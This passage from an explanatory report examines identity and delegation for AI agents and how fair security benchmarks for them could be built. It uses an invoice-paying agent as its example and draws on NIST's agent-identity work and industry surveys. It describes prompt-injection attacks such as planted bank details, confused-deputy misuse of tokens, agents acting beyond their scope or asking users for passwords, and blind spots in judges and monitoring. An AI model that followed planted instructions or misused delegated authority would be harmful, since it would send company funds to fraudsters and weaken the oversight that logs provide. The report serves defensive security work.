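| A: the accounts agent, for this task | Read the chair invoice, the order and supplier record S-2041; draft one payment to S-2041 of up to €6,000 |
| B: the second agent | Read supplier record S-2041 |

If the second agent tries to change the supplier's bank account, the supplier database should reject the change. Maria could make that change herself, but she can't pass the permission through an agent that isn't allowed to have it. The second agent's token should also expire no later than the first agent's.

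To enforce the rule, the accounts agent can present its token to the identity service and request a narrower one for the second agent. The service compares the requested permissions with the accounts agent's own and refuses any request that exceeds them. SpruceID, a digital identity company, proposes that if the second agent needs more permissions, it should send a request to a human approver or another authorised agent. The request should contain enough context for someone who hasn't followed the task to judge it.

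Existing standards support parts of this process. OAuth's Token Exchange extension lets a program swap one token for another and can record the sequence of agents inside the new token. But the issuer decides whether the new token must be narrower, and the receiving system is supposed to base its decision on the current agent, treating earlier ones as background information. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* likewise says that OAuth can handle one party acting for another but doesn't fully settle what happens when agent A delegates to B and B calls on C. According to NIST, a specification in development called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry the authorisation along such a chain and help ensure it narrows at each step. Zheng and Zhang found that A2A set no limit on the permissions one agent could pass to another, so a company can't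 rely on it to narrow them.

The rule has two gaps even when a company enforces it. The first is that it doesn't limit the total across helpers. If the accounts agent gives three helpers permission to draft one €6,000 payment each, each helper's permissions fit inside A, but together they can draft €18,000 in payments. To prevent this, the payment system has to count the drafts across all three tokens.

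The other gap arises because the second agent may have permissions of its own. If it normally maintains supplier records, it may hold another token that lets it change bank details. A request from the accounts agent could lead it to use that token instead of the narrow one. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. To prevent this, the second agent's software has to use only the delegated token for delegated work.

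### What the log has to record

An investigator who looks only at the payment system's log will miss the step in which one agent delegated to another. The log therefore has to link each token to the one from which it came. For the chair payment, the combined records might look like this:

| Time | Event | Permission used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Maria asks the accounts agent to prepare payment for the chairs | Maria's login | Identity service issues tokens T1 (payment system) and T2 (supplier database) to the accounts agent |
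| 09:03 | Accounts agent delegates the supplier lookup | T2 | Identity service issues T3 to the second agent, with T2 as its parent |
| 09:04 | Second agent reads supplier record S-2041 | T3 | Allowed |
| 09:05 | Second agent tries to change the bank account | T3 | Refused: action outside T3 |
| 09:07 | Accounts agent drafts a payment of €6,000 | T1 | Allowed: draft 8841 |

The refused request at 09:05 is worth keeping in the log because it may be the first sign that someone has manipulated the second agent. The log should hold the tokens' identifiers, not the tokens themselves, because anyone who can read the log could use a logged token until it expires.

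Maria's original request belongs in the record too. Without the 09:00 entry, an investigator could tell that the accounts agent had permission to draft the payment, but not what Maria had asked for. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of its comments to NIST, the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, wants logs that clearly separate what a person intended from what an agent did. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) also calls for audit trails that tie actions to an agent's identity.

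This is harder than the five lines in the table make it look. The events come from the identity service, the supplier database and the payment system, which may all use different names for the same agent. Somebody also has to protect the records against later changes, including changes by an agent with access to the log.

### NIST's concept paper

Booth and colleagues wrote their February 2026 paper to plan a possible demonstration project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The paper groups the technical work into five areas: distinguishing agents from people, authorising agents, linking them to the users who delegate to them, logging their actions, and tracking the data they use. It considers existing standards for this work, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM, and doesn't propose a new protocol.

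Much of the paper consists of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should stay fixed or change with each task. SpruceID answers that the identity should last but its permissions should expire. This seems sensible because it keeps the agent's history under one identity without letting the agent keep old permissions.

Permissions are harder to judge when an agent combines data. An agent may have permission to read a department's total salary bill and its staff list. Together, these reveal a person's salary if the department has only one employee, though not if it has 50. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should judge the sensitivity of such combinations, and whether the user is entitled to see the result. Listing permitted systems one by one in a token doesn't settle either question.

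The proposed project starts with agents inside companies, such as those that manage calendars, analyse security data or deploy software, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. At first, it would cover the accounts agent but not an unknown supplier's agent. The paper also includes a question about how to handle an agent acting "on behalf of" a person, but none specifically about chains of several agents, which NIST's August post covers.

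The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which uses "SI" for "super intelligence"), NCCoE now offers a summary of the comments and invites further feedback. In an August post, NIST promised a follow-up on principles for durable agent design, and Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The project's planned end product is a practice guide with example systems built from commercial technology.

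### A valid token doesn't show what the user wanted

Suppose the accounts agent picks the wrong one of the company's two suppliers called Meyer and requests a token for a €6,000 draft. Maria is allowed to pay either supplier, so the identity service issues the token. The draft for the wrong supplier then passes every check in the payment system, because the signature is valid, the agent is the right one, the action is permitted and the amount is within the limit.

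A more detailed token helps only if its details come from a reliable source. If the identity service takes the bank account from the company's supplier records, the payment system can reject a different account that a fraudster has planted in the invoice. But if the agent copies the account number from that invoice into its token request, the token will authorise a payment to the fraudster. The fifth area in the concept paper, tracking where an agent's data came from, could therefore matter a good deal. With a record showing that the account number came from an email, the payment system could refuse it or require a separate check.

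Narrow permissions still limit the damage. The Cloud Security Alliance describes an attacker who manipulated a support agent into disclosing data with a token that still worked after a pilot project ended. If the token had covered only a single lookup and expired with the pilot, the attack would have disclosed nothing and left an odd entry in the log. In the accounts department, limiting the agent to one draft to one supplier would stop a planted instruction to pay ten others, but it wouldn't catch a mistake about which supplier Maria meant.

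One remedy is to ask Maria, which is probably right for large payments. However, NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them by reflex. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending repeated login prompts until a tired employee accepts one. An agent that can ask Maria questions can also ask for things it shouldn't have, such as her password, which would let it act as her again. As an alternative, NIST mentions having a person approve a plan for the whole task in advance. Maria could then confirm the supplier, the account and the amount once, although she would need to check them against something other than the invoice.

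## What do organisations say would raise their confidence?

A company that wants to use agents more widely probably can't afford safeguards such as better logs, shorter-lived credentials and a central off switch all at once. Two surveys from January 2026 asked IT and security staff what would help, and their results on standards look contradictory. In one, 30% of respondents chose standard ways for agents to authenticate. In the other, 95% said that Cross App Access (XAA), the protocol that lets a company control agents' access centrally, would improve their confidence in deploying AI.

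### Six options or one protocol

Baron (2026) wrote up the first survey for the Cloud Security Alliance, which received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. They chose the capabilities that would most improve their ability to scale agents safely:

| Capability | Share who chose it | What it could mean for the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time visibility into agents' actions | 52% | Staff can watch it draft the chair payment |
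| Clear separation between agent and human identities | 45% | The payment system records the agent, and not Maria, as the drafter |
| Short-lived access for each task | 32% | Its permission ends soon after it drafts the payment |
| Standard ways for agents to authenticate | 30% | It proves its identity in the same way to all 30 systems |
| Better guardrails against misuse through prompts | 30% | Software checks each invoice for planted instructions |
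| Immediate kill switch or revocation | 24% | An administrator can stop it at once |

The shares add up to 213%, so respondents picked slightly more than two of the six options on average. The question asked what would help most, so respondents may have left out other options they thought would help.

The answers also depend on what respondents already have. The kill switch ranked last, but 64% of respondents were at least moderately confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access. A company that can already do this gains little from another kill switch, even if it relies heavily on the one it has.

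The 95% figure comes from Okta's *Survey* (2026), for which the research firm AlphaSights questioned 150 IT and security decision-makers. Okta promotes XAA, and the question didn't include any competing protocols. Okta's write-up omits the question's exact wording and how large an improvement respondents expected, so the 95% may include many who expected a small one.

The same person could easily give both answers. Suppose the head of IT at the company that bought the chairs answers both surveys. In the first, she chooses visibility and separate identities because the payment system can't currently distinguish the agent from Maria. In the second, she agrees that XAA would improve her confidence because she could see which applications the agent can reach. She is then among both the 70% who didn't choose standard authentication and the 95% who welcomed a standard protocol.

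Okta also asked respondents to rank the benefits of a solution like XAA. Limiting agents to the permissions they need had the highest average rank, while respondents mentioned central management and revocation most often. The protocol helps companies do both, but they could also do both in other ways. The 95% may therefore reflect a wish for tighter control more than for a common standard.

Other conditional questions also get nearly unanimous answers. Millares (2026) reported in *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* that 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents change live systems on their own "provided the right safeguards are in place". Only leaders who objected to agents even with safeguards they considered right would say no. When a Harvard Business Review survey asked about trust without that condition, only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run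 their core business processes (Lichtenberg, 2025, in *HBR*).

Baron's survey also had a sponsor with a commercial interest. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire. Most of the six options resemble things an identity company might sell, and an independent security test wasn't among them. The survey is still the better guide to priorities because it gave respondents options to choose between.

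### Okta's claim about deployment speed

Okta says its data highlight "a direct correlation between standardized protocols and deployment velocity". Finding one would require data on which companies use a standard protocol and how long each takes to deploy an agent, and Okta's published results include neither. They show that people expect XAA to improve their confidence and that 69% think security concerns are slowing adoption. A protocol that eased those concerns would plausibly speed up deployment, but this is an inference from opinions.

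Even if Okta had timed every company's deployments, a correlation would also have been hard to establish, because about 142 of the 150 respondents (95%) said yes and only about eight did not.

A better test would compare how many days similar companies with and without XAA take to move from pilot to production. The result could still mislead, because a company with a well-run central identity service can adopt XAA more easily and may deploy agents faster anyway. Comparing applications with and without XAA inside one company would reduce that problem, though faster deployment wouldn't necessarily mean safer deployment.

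Okta makes a similar leap when it says that 76% of decision-makers see XAA as a critical or strong influence on what they buy and renew. The 76% combines the 17% who called agent security controls a significant requirement for renewals with the 59% who said they would have a strong positive influence. Okta presents those answers as being about agent controls in general, of which XAA is only one. For a software vendor deciding what to build, the 17% is probably more useful, since these customers are the most likely to leave if the controls are missing.

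### How precise is the 30% figure?

If Baron's 228 respondents were a random sample from a much larger population, the usual 95% margin of error for the 30% figure would be:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 228) ≈ 0.059, or about 6 percentage points

That gives a range of roughly 24% to 36%, which is too wide to rank short-lived access (32%), standard authentication (30%) and guardrails (30%) reliably. Visibility's 22-point lead over standard authentication is more reliable, because the margin of error on that lead is at most about 11 points, which it would reach only if nobody chose both options.

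The same formula gives a margin of about 3.5 points for Okta's 95%. The difference between the questions can explain the 65-point gap between the surveys, which is too large to plausibly be sampling error.

The true error is probably larger than these margins, because the formula assumes that chance alone decided who took part. People who answer an online survey about agent identity probably care more about the subject than people who ignore it. Suppose 20% of all security professionals would choose standard authentication, and they are 1.7 times as likely as the others to respond. The survey result would then be 30%. Collecting 22,800 responses in the same way would shrink the calculated margin to 0.6 points, but the result would still be 10 points too high.

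Docker's *The State of Agentic AI Report* is based on a survey of 805 people from a commercial online panel. Docker calls it "technically impossible and improper" to give a margin of error for such a survey, because nobody knows how well the panel represents the wider population.

Docker also asked people whether they could explain "Greenfield as a Service", a term it had made up, and removed anyone who said yes. Okta's account mentions no such check, and someone who had never heard of XAA could have agreed that it would help.

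### Security worries among companies that use MCP

In Docker's survey, 41% of organisations using MCP, a shared protocol, had concerns about security or compliance. Similar shares complained about running servers and clients (42%) and about installation and configuration (41%). Among teams at an early stage with agents, 46% were worried about security and compliance. Experience may have reassured some of the more advanced teams, or the most worried teams may have stayed at an early stage.

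When Docker asked respondents about their biggest security challenges with MCP servers, 46% named finding and dealing with vulnerabilities such as prompt injection, 40% named access controls and credentials, and 35% weren't sure which servers they could trust. A common way to call tools clearly hadn't solved these problems. It may still have helped, but the survey can't show whether it did because it had no comparison group of similar companies that connected their agents without MCP.

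Docker concludes that most teams use MCP in "leap-of-faith mode", without the assurances they would demand from mature software. Yet only 1% of respondents chose the answer that they hadn't evaluated MCP's security closely. Respondents can name a worry without having investigated it, so Docker may be right, but these figures don't establish it. Docker also sells container software, and its report recommends containers as the foundation for agents.

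For *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026), Stacklok asked 100 technical leaders at software companies in December 2025 what was blocking or slowing their adoption of MCP. Security was the most common answer, named by 64%, compared with 40% for cost. Many of these answers may describe problems that respondents expected rather than ones they had encountered, because 39% had only a basic understanding of MCP servers and no hands-on experience, while 11% were building or using them in production.

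The list of obstacles did not include a lack of standards or a lack of comparable security results. Only 1% of respondents picked "other", but that is weak evidence that they had no such complaint, because people tend to choose from the answers a survey lists.

### Questions that name standards or benchmarks

The published results of these surveys include no question on whether a shared security benchmark would raise confidence, which makes it harder to assess the claim that companies want shared standards so that they can compare their security. Baron's option on authentication and Okta's question on XAA come closest to asking about standard connections between agents and company systems, but neither mentions comparison with other companies.

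Akto, which sells security software for agents, found in *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) that 42% of respondents weren't confident about securing interactions between agents and systems. Another 30% were neutral, so at most 28% were confident.

In *The State of Agentic AI Security 2025*, an article by Vineet (2025), a member of Akto's staff, describes what the security leaders wanted, including complete logs of agents' actions, strict limits on what agents can do, strong identity checks and the ability to block unsafe actions in advance. The list doesn't include standard protocols or benchmarks. The nearest item is in the press release, where Akto (2025) says enterprises expect "standardized permission boundaries" for all MCP tools within a year. A company could meet that expectation with one set of rules for its own agents, without learning anything about other companies'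 agents.

Akto's sample size is uncertain. Its press release says "hundreds" of security leaders took part, its website says "100+", and Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported "more than 100". For a random sample, the margin of error on the 42% figure would be almost 10 percentage points with 100 respondents and less than 6 with 300.

Jitterbit (2026), an integration company, surveyed a much larger sample of 1,501 IT decision-makers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Brazil. Respondents chose up to three criteria that most influenced their purchases of AI tools. Of the five criteria, "AI accountability" was chosen most often (47%) and ready-made integration with existing systems least often (36%). The latter is the closest to what a shared protocol offers.

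However, Jitterbit defined accountability to include security, auditability, traceability, guardrails and responsible-use controls. Buyers who cared about any one of these could choose accountability, whereas integration was a single concern. If Jitterbit had listed the five separately, the ranking might have been quite different.

Standards are more prominent in surveys about payments. Visa reports that 43% of acquirers, the firms that process card payments for merchants, say standards for tying agents to identities and credentials must exist before agent shopping can grow. This is stronger than Okta's finding because these acquirers consider standards a precondition. But the finding concerns agents that buy things for consumers, and more acquirers (56%) named redesigning liability rules as the main barrier.

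Merchants have similar worries. In PayPal's *What merchants really think about agentic commerce*, nearly two-thirds said a standard liability framework was urgently needed. If an agent ordered 40 chairs instead of four, an identity standard could show which agent placed the order, but merchants would still need a liability rule to determine who pays for the extra 36.

New standards also create work for the people who have to follow them. MuleSoft, an integration firm that Salesforce owns, found that 40% of respondents were using A2A protocols and 39% MCP, yet 68% of IT leaders found it hard to keep up with emerging standards for agents.

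### Confidence compared with controls

The lack of questions about benchmarks would matter less if confidence closely tracked security, because companies could report how confident they were instead. Several surveys asked about both confidence and controls, so their results show how well the two match.

The widest gap between confidence and practice appears in Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, a survey of 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. While 94% were confident that their agents didn't have more access than they needed, only 33% limited agents to the permissions their tasks require (least-privilege access). If the other 67% didn't, at least 61% of respondents (94 + 67 − 100) were confident without having least-privilege access in place.

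The gap remains even without the people in the 94% who were only "somewhat" confident. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 48.5% were "very confident". Even if everyone who provided least-privilege access was in that group, about 16% of all respondents would still have been very confident without providing it.

The most common arrangement, at 38%, was broad access that someone reviewed periodically. Another 11% gave each agent all the permissions of the person who deployed it. In the accounts department, that would let Maria's agent release payments as well as draft them. Some agents with broad access may need all of it, so these answers don't prove that any particular agent had too much. But 65% of respondents said that an agent had acted outside its intended scope.

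Baron's report also says that confidence exceeds controls, but with less support. It compares the 57% who were at least moderately confident that agents had clear identities and suitable access with the 22% who applied their access rules to agents "very consistently". The 57% combines the top two answers, while the 22% counts only the top one. Most of the gap disappears when both are counted the same way. Counting only the top answer, 17% were very confident and 22% were very consistent. Counting the top two, the figures are 57% and 54%.

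A better sign of weak control in Baron's survey is that 33% of respondents didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed, and another 9% said rarely or never. Some of the 33% may have colleagues who know, since each respondent answered for a whole organisation and only 28% said the security team was mainly responsible for agents' access. Still, anyone who doesn't know how long a stolen credential would work has little basis for confidence on that point.

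The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found a different mismatch in a survey for Token Security, which drew 418 responses. While 68% reported high confidence that they could see the agents they were running, 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year, so at least half must have given both answers. The two answers can be consistent, because a company has to search for unknown agents to find them, and one that searches well will find more. Repeated discoveries are harder to excuse, and 41% had found unknown agents more than once.

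Small changes in wording can change such figures considerably. When the data security company Rubrik surveyed more than 1,600 leaders, only 23% reported "full" visibility of their agents, according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*. In its own report, Rubrik says even that figure is likely to be too high.

Identity systems fared somewhat worse than visibility. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) found that 18% of respondents were highly confident that their current systems could manage agents' identities, and 35% were moderately confident. The identity company Strata paid for the survey, which drew 285 responses in September and October 2025.

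Two summaries of the same survey give different impressions of one result. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported in a press release that 84% doubted they could pass a compliance audit of their agents' behaviour or access controls. Strata writes that "less than half" felt they could pass such a review. Both statements can be true, but few readers of Strata's summary would guess that the share might be as low as 16%.

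| Survey | What respondents rated | Answers counted as confident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cequence Security | Agents have no more access than they need | Very or somewhat confident | 94% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | They can see the agents they run | High confidence | 68% |
| Baron, for Aembit | Agents have clear identities and suitable access | Very or moderately confident | 57% |
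| Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata | Identity systems can manage agents | Highly or moderately confident | 53% |
| Akto | They can secure interactions between agents and systems | Neither unconfident nor neutral | At most 28% |

Averaging these figures or reading them as a trend would be wrong, because the respondents rated different things on different scales and the surveys reached different people. All five sponsors also sell security or identity products, and either high or low confidence can help them do so. Akto can present low confidence as evidence that companies know they need help, and Cequence can present high confidence as evidence that companies haven't yet recognised that need.

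### What a confident answer can show

How confident companies say they are is reasonable evidence of what they may do next. If a finance director refuses to approve an agent because of security worries, the agent goes unused whether or not those worries are justified. Fortune (2025) reported that 31% of respondents to the Harvard Business Review survey named cybersecurity and privacy among the biggest obstacles to using agents. A vendor could reasonably use such answers to decide which features to offer first.

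Organisations' statements about their confidence are weak evidence of whether an agent is secure. Randolph Barr, the head of security at Cequence, told SecureWorld that confidence in agents usually measures "compliance, not cyber", because people assume that following a process makes them secure. For example, a manager may answer "very confident" because she knows the accounts department has a policy of giving agents only the permissions they need, even if she has never checked whether the payment system enforces it.

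Testing can also make a company more secure but less confident. Suppose two companies run the same invoice agent with the same permissions. The first has never tested it and is very confident. The second tests it with planted bank details, sees a few payments go to the wrong accounts and reports only slight confidence. If the second company then requires a separate check on every change of bank details, it could be safer than the first despite reporting less confidence.

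Asking companies about their controls is more informative than asking about their feelings, but the answers are still self-reported. In Baron's survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the person or system that started them, but only 32% said they could very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. A company can test the first claim by picking a recent payment made by an agent and asking someone to find out who requested it. In the Cequence survey, 46% of organisations said they couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done over the past 30 days.

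## What would a fair comparison of deployment security require?

Suppose firm A and firm B both use agents to handle invoices, and a finance director wants to know which agent a fraudster could trick more easily. Both agents connect through MCP, and both firms say they are very confident in their safeguards. The director needs a measure that testers can apply the same way at both firms. The candidates are configuration checks, attack tests, incident rates and self-rated maturity.

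### Four kinds of measure

In a configuration check, a tester examines how a firm has set up its deployment, such as whether the payment system rejects expired tokens and whether the agent can release payments. Most of these checks have yes-or-no answers, and the security team can see from a failed check what to fix. But passing doesn't show whether the agent would accept a planted bank account number. Firms A and B could pass the same 50 checks while using different language models, one of them much easier to fool.

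An attack test, such as sending the agent invoices with false bank details, shows directly how the agent reacts to hostile text, but only for the attacks the tester tried. The test usually has to run on a copy of the deployment, since a firm is unlikely to let testers send real money to false accounts.

An incident rate is the number of security incidents divided by the amount of use. If firm A's agent had three incidents in 60,000 payments and firm B's had one in 5,000, the rates are 0.5 and 2 per 10,000 payments, so A did better despite having more incidents. These rates reflect real attackers and real losses, but they also depend on how many criminals happened to target each firm and how many incidents the firm noticed. A firm could report the lowest rate because its logs missed the most incidents. OpenTelemetry (2026), an open project for monitoring software, warned in November that an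 empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

In a self-rated maturity assessment, a firm scores its own practices, perhaps from 1 for "no policy on agents" to 5 for "policy enforced everywhere". A security team can use the score to plan its work and check its progress against the plan. The score is a poor basis for comparing firms, because two firms with the same practices can score themselves differently.

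Attack tests are the closest of the four to what people usually mean by a security benchmark for agents, and the easiest to get wrong.

### Attack success and useful work

*AgentDojo* (2024) describes a test environment in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks with simulated tools. Each test case pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal, which gives two basic measures:

- Attack success rate = cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal ÷ all cases
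- Useful work under attack = cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly, with no harmful side effects ÷ all cases

In the earlier example of 200 test invoices, six payments went to false accounts, an attack success rate of 3%. If the agent also drafted 150 correct payments and drafted nothing for the other 44 invoices, its useful work under attack was 75%. An agent that refused every invoice would score 0% on both measures.

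Safeguards that stop the same share of attacks can differ greatly in how much useful work they let an agent complete, so a fair comparison should measure both. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 7.5% of attacks succeeded against each of two defences, but the agent completed 40% of its work with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor. Testers should also measure useful work when nobody is attacking, to show how much a safeguard hinders the agent in normal use. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a filter called PIGuard cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks to 0%, while the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. A firm would probably switch such a filter off, and the 0% would then no longer apply to its deployment.

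Testers also have to agree on which attacks to count. If the agent never opens 80 of the 200 planted invoices, six successes are 3% of all the attacks but 5% of the 120 that reached it. *MetaPI* (2026) reports both kinds of rate. The 3% is more useful for judging the whole deployment if a mail filter caught the other 80, while the 5% is a better measure of the agent itself.

Studies can also define a successful attack differently. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which the agent must complete the attacker's goal with the right details, and a relaxed one that also counts failed attempts. If an agent tries to pay a thief but gets the account number wrong, the attack counts as successful only under the relaxed definition.

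### Two successes in 100 and none in 20

Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks on firm A's agent and two succeed, then runs 20 on firm B's agent and none succeed. The attack success rates are 2% and 0%, so B looks safer.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For firm A it runs from about 0.2% to 7.0%, and for firm B from 0% to about 16.8%. B's true rate could be lower than A's or much higher, so the test hasn't shown that B is safer.

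B's upper limit comes from a short calculation. If each attack has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − p)²⁰. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 2.5%:

1 − 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.168, or 16.8%

Even if B's true rate were 2%, all 20 attacks on its agent would still fail about 67% of the time. The agent would have to withstand 183 attacks in a row to bring the upper limit below 2%.

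Published results can rest on few test cases too. The rates in *The Devil is in the Context* are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 test cases. If there were 40, the best defence, at 2.5%, let through one successful attack, and the two at 7.5% let through three each.

### How 1% becomes 63%

A fraudster can send 100 invoices almost as cheaply as one. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance and 100 attempts, this gives:

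1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

One firm could therefore report 1% and another 63% for identical agents because one counted single attempts and the other counted batches of 100. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this kind of mismatch in a published comparison of two ways to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. One method's 89% success rate came from picking the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the other's 31% came from a single answer. If each answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers would include at least one harmful answer about 98% of the time.

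*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) avoids the confusion by putting the number of attempts in the measure's name. For example, "Success@25" would be the share of cases in which at least one of 25 attempts works.

Real attempts don't follow the formula exactly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST tried attacks with five goals 25 times each, and reported in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 would have been almost 100%, so some attacks must have kept failing when CAISI repeated them.

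Averages hide this difference. Suppose a tester has 100 different attacks. Each has a 1% chance of working against firm C, while one always works against firm D and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1% for both firms. A fraudster who picks one attack at random and repeats it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once against C, but only a 1% chance against D. If the fraudster tries each attack once instead, the chance is still 63% against C but 100% against D. A fair comparison would therefore publish results for each attack, along with the number of attempts.

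### What the firms would have to hold equal

A fair comparison first requires firms to test the same parts of their deployments. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) traces an agent's security to its model, memory, design patterns, tools and guardrails. Suppose two firms each have a clerk who can stop bad payments. If firm A tests its whole deployment and firm B tests only its language model, only A's result will include the payments its clerk stops.

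Ranking firms or publishing an industry average also requires knowing which deployments exist. If 500 firms run invoice agents and 40 volunteer their results, the average may describe the 40 most careful firms. A firm may not know how many deployments it has, as the Token Security survey showed.

A fair comparison also requires the same attacks and the same mix of tasks. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests of one undefended model, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left the most to the agent, and in 13.9% when the instructions were complete. At those rates, a firm that left that much to the agent in 80% of its tasks and gave complete instructions in the rest would see about 56% of attacks succeed. A firm with the opposite mix would see about 24% succeed, even with the same model and the same attacks.

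The choice of attacks can also favour one firm. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. If a tester develops all the attacks using firm A's weaker agent, firm B's agent may look safer than it would against attacks developed for it.

Settings need to be public because small differences in them can change the result. In *Render Before Reading*, no attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default instructions. The researchers read the records and found that the agent had often put off financial tasks with missing details. They then told it that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification, which reduced this hesitation. A reader who didn't know the instructions could mistake the hesitation for resistance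 to attack. *MetaPI* labels each result with a code computed from the attack, the defence, the models, the instructions, the limit on steps and other settings, so changing any of them changes the code.

Someone independent also has to decide which attacks succeeded. Many tests use a language model as the judge, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how this can create a difference where none exists. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But it makes different mistakes on each system, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. For instance, a judge that recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes would report:

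0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60%

For the invoice agents, the tester could avoid most of this problem by checking whether a draft to the false account exists in the payment system.

A shared protocol such as MCP or A2A helps with some of these conditions:

| Condition | What the protocol supplies | What it makes easier | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same unit | Nothing | Nothing | Deciding what counts as one deployment |
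| A known set of deployments | Nothing | Finding agents that publish A2A cards, or that a company connects through XAA | Hidden agents and firms that don't take part |
| The same attacks and attacker effort | A common message format for test tools | Connecting the same test tools to each agent | The choice of attacks, the number of attempts and the attackers' skill |
| A record of useful work lost | Nothing | Giving each agent the same practice tasks | Deciding which tasks matter and when the agent has completed them |
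| Disclosed settings | The protocol version and the list of tools | Listing the tools of many servers automatically | The model, its instructions and most safeguards |
| Common activity logs | In MCP, standard names for the data that links steps | Following one task across several systems | Whether a firm keeps logs, and what it records |
| Independent checking | Nothing | Nothing | Who runs the test and who can inspect the results |

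The protocol doesn't fully meet any of the seven conditions. It mainly makes testing easier, because a tester can write one fake payment system and connect it to many agents. This helps because firms may not test at all if each test needs special software.

### OpenTelemetry and the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework

Two open formats could supply much of the logging that the protocols lack. OpenTelemetry records the steps that software takes during a task and links them into a trace. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to details such as the agent's identifier and version, the model, the type of operation and any error. If firms A and B both follow these conventions, an investigator can search either firm's traces for "execute_tool" to find the agent's tool calls.

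Logging the model's instructions and the text of its messages is optional. A log can therefore follow the rules and show that the agent drafted a €6,000 payment, but omit the planted sentence that led to it. Firms may have good reasons to leave out the text, since invoices and emails often contain personal data, but leaving it out makes attacks harder to recognise.

The July 2026 revision of MCP relies on OpenTelemetry more than earlier ones did. According to *Agent observability*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the revision standardizes the names of the data that links one step to the next. It also marks MCP's own logging feature for removal and recommends OpenTelemetry instead. A single trace could then link the agent, the MCP server and the payment system, if all three keep compatible records.

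OpenTelemetry's rules for AI are still unfinished, with the official status "Development". Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June that the project had moved them to a separate repository. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) noted that this repository had no official release as of 21 August.

Products that claim to support the rules also differ. Zach Groves, an engineer at Datadog, reviewed more than a dozen of them in May for *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (2026). He found that some replaced the standard names with their own, one sent every number as text, and another wrote "gemini" where the standard has "gcp.gemini". He warned that mismatched names can produce zeros on a dashboard without an error message. A firm with this fault could appear to have had no failed tool calls. He still thought support was improving quickly, and several popular toolkits for building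 agents now produce the format themselves.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security events, such as logins and alerts, from different products. Version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added fields for AI models and their use, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. Member states of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations body, backed OCSF as an international standard in December 2025, with formal approval planned by June 2026. OWASP has also published a way to record an agent's tool calls as ordinary OCSF events. According to OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF*, this method supports both MCP and A2A.

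OpenTelemetry can show how the chair payment passed through the software, and OCSF can put the payment beside a suspicious login from the same morning. According to AWS, the formats' maintainers have begun to work together, which would help security teams that now have to search in two places.

Common logs would make incident rates easier to compare, but firms would still need to agree on what an incident is. Firm A might count every payment drafted to a wrong account, including those a clerk stops, while firm B counts only the payments that lose money. If each firm's agent drafts ten bad payments and clerks stop nine of them, A reports ten incidents and B reports one.

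### When a better score doesn't mean a safer agent

An attack success rate counts every success equally, even though some agents' permissions put far more money at risk than others'. Suppose 5% of attacks succeed against an agent that can pay out up to €500, and 1% succeed against an agent that can pay out up to €50,000. If each successful attack takes the full amount, the average loss per attack is €25 for the first agent and €500 for the second, so the agent with the lower success rate loses 20 times as much.

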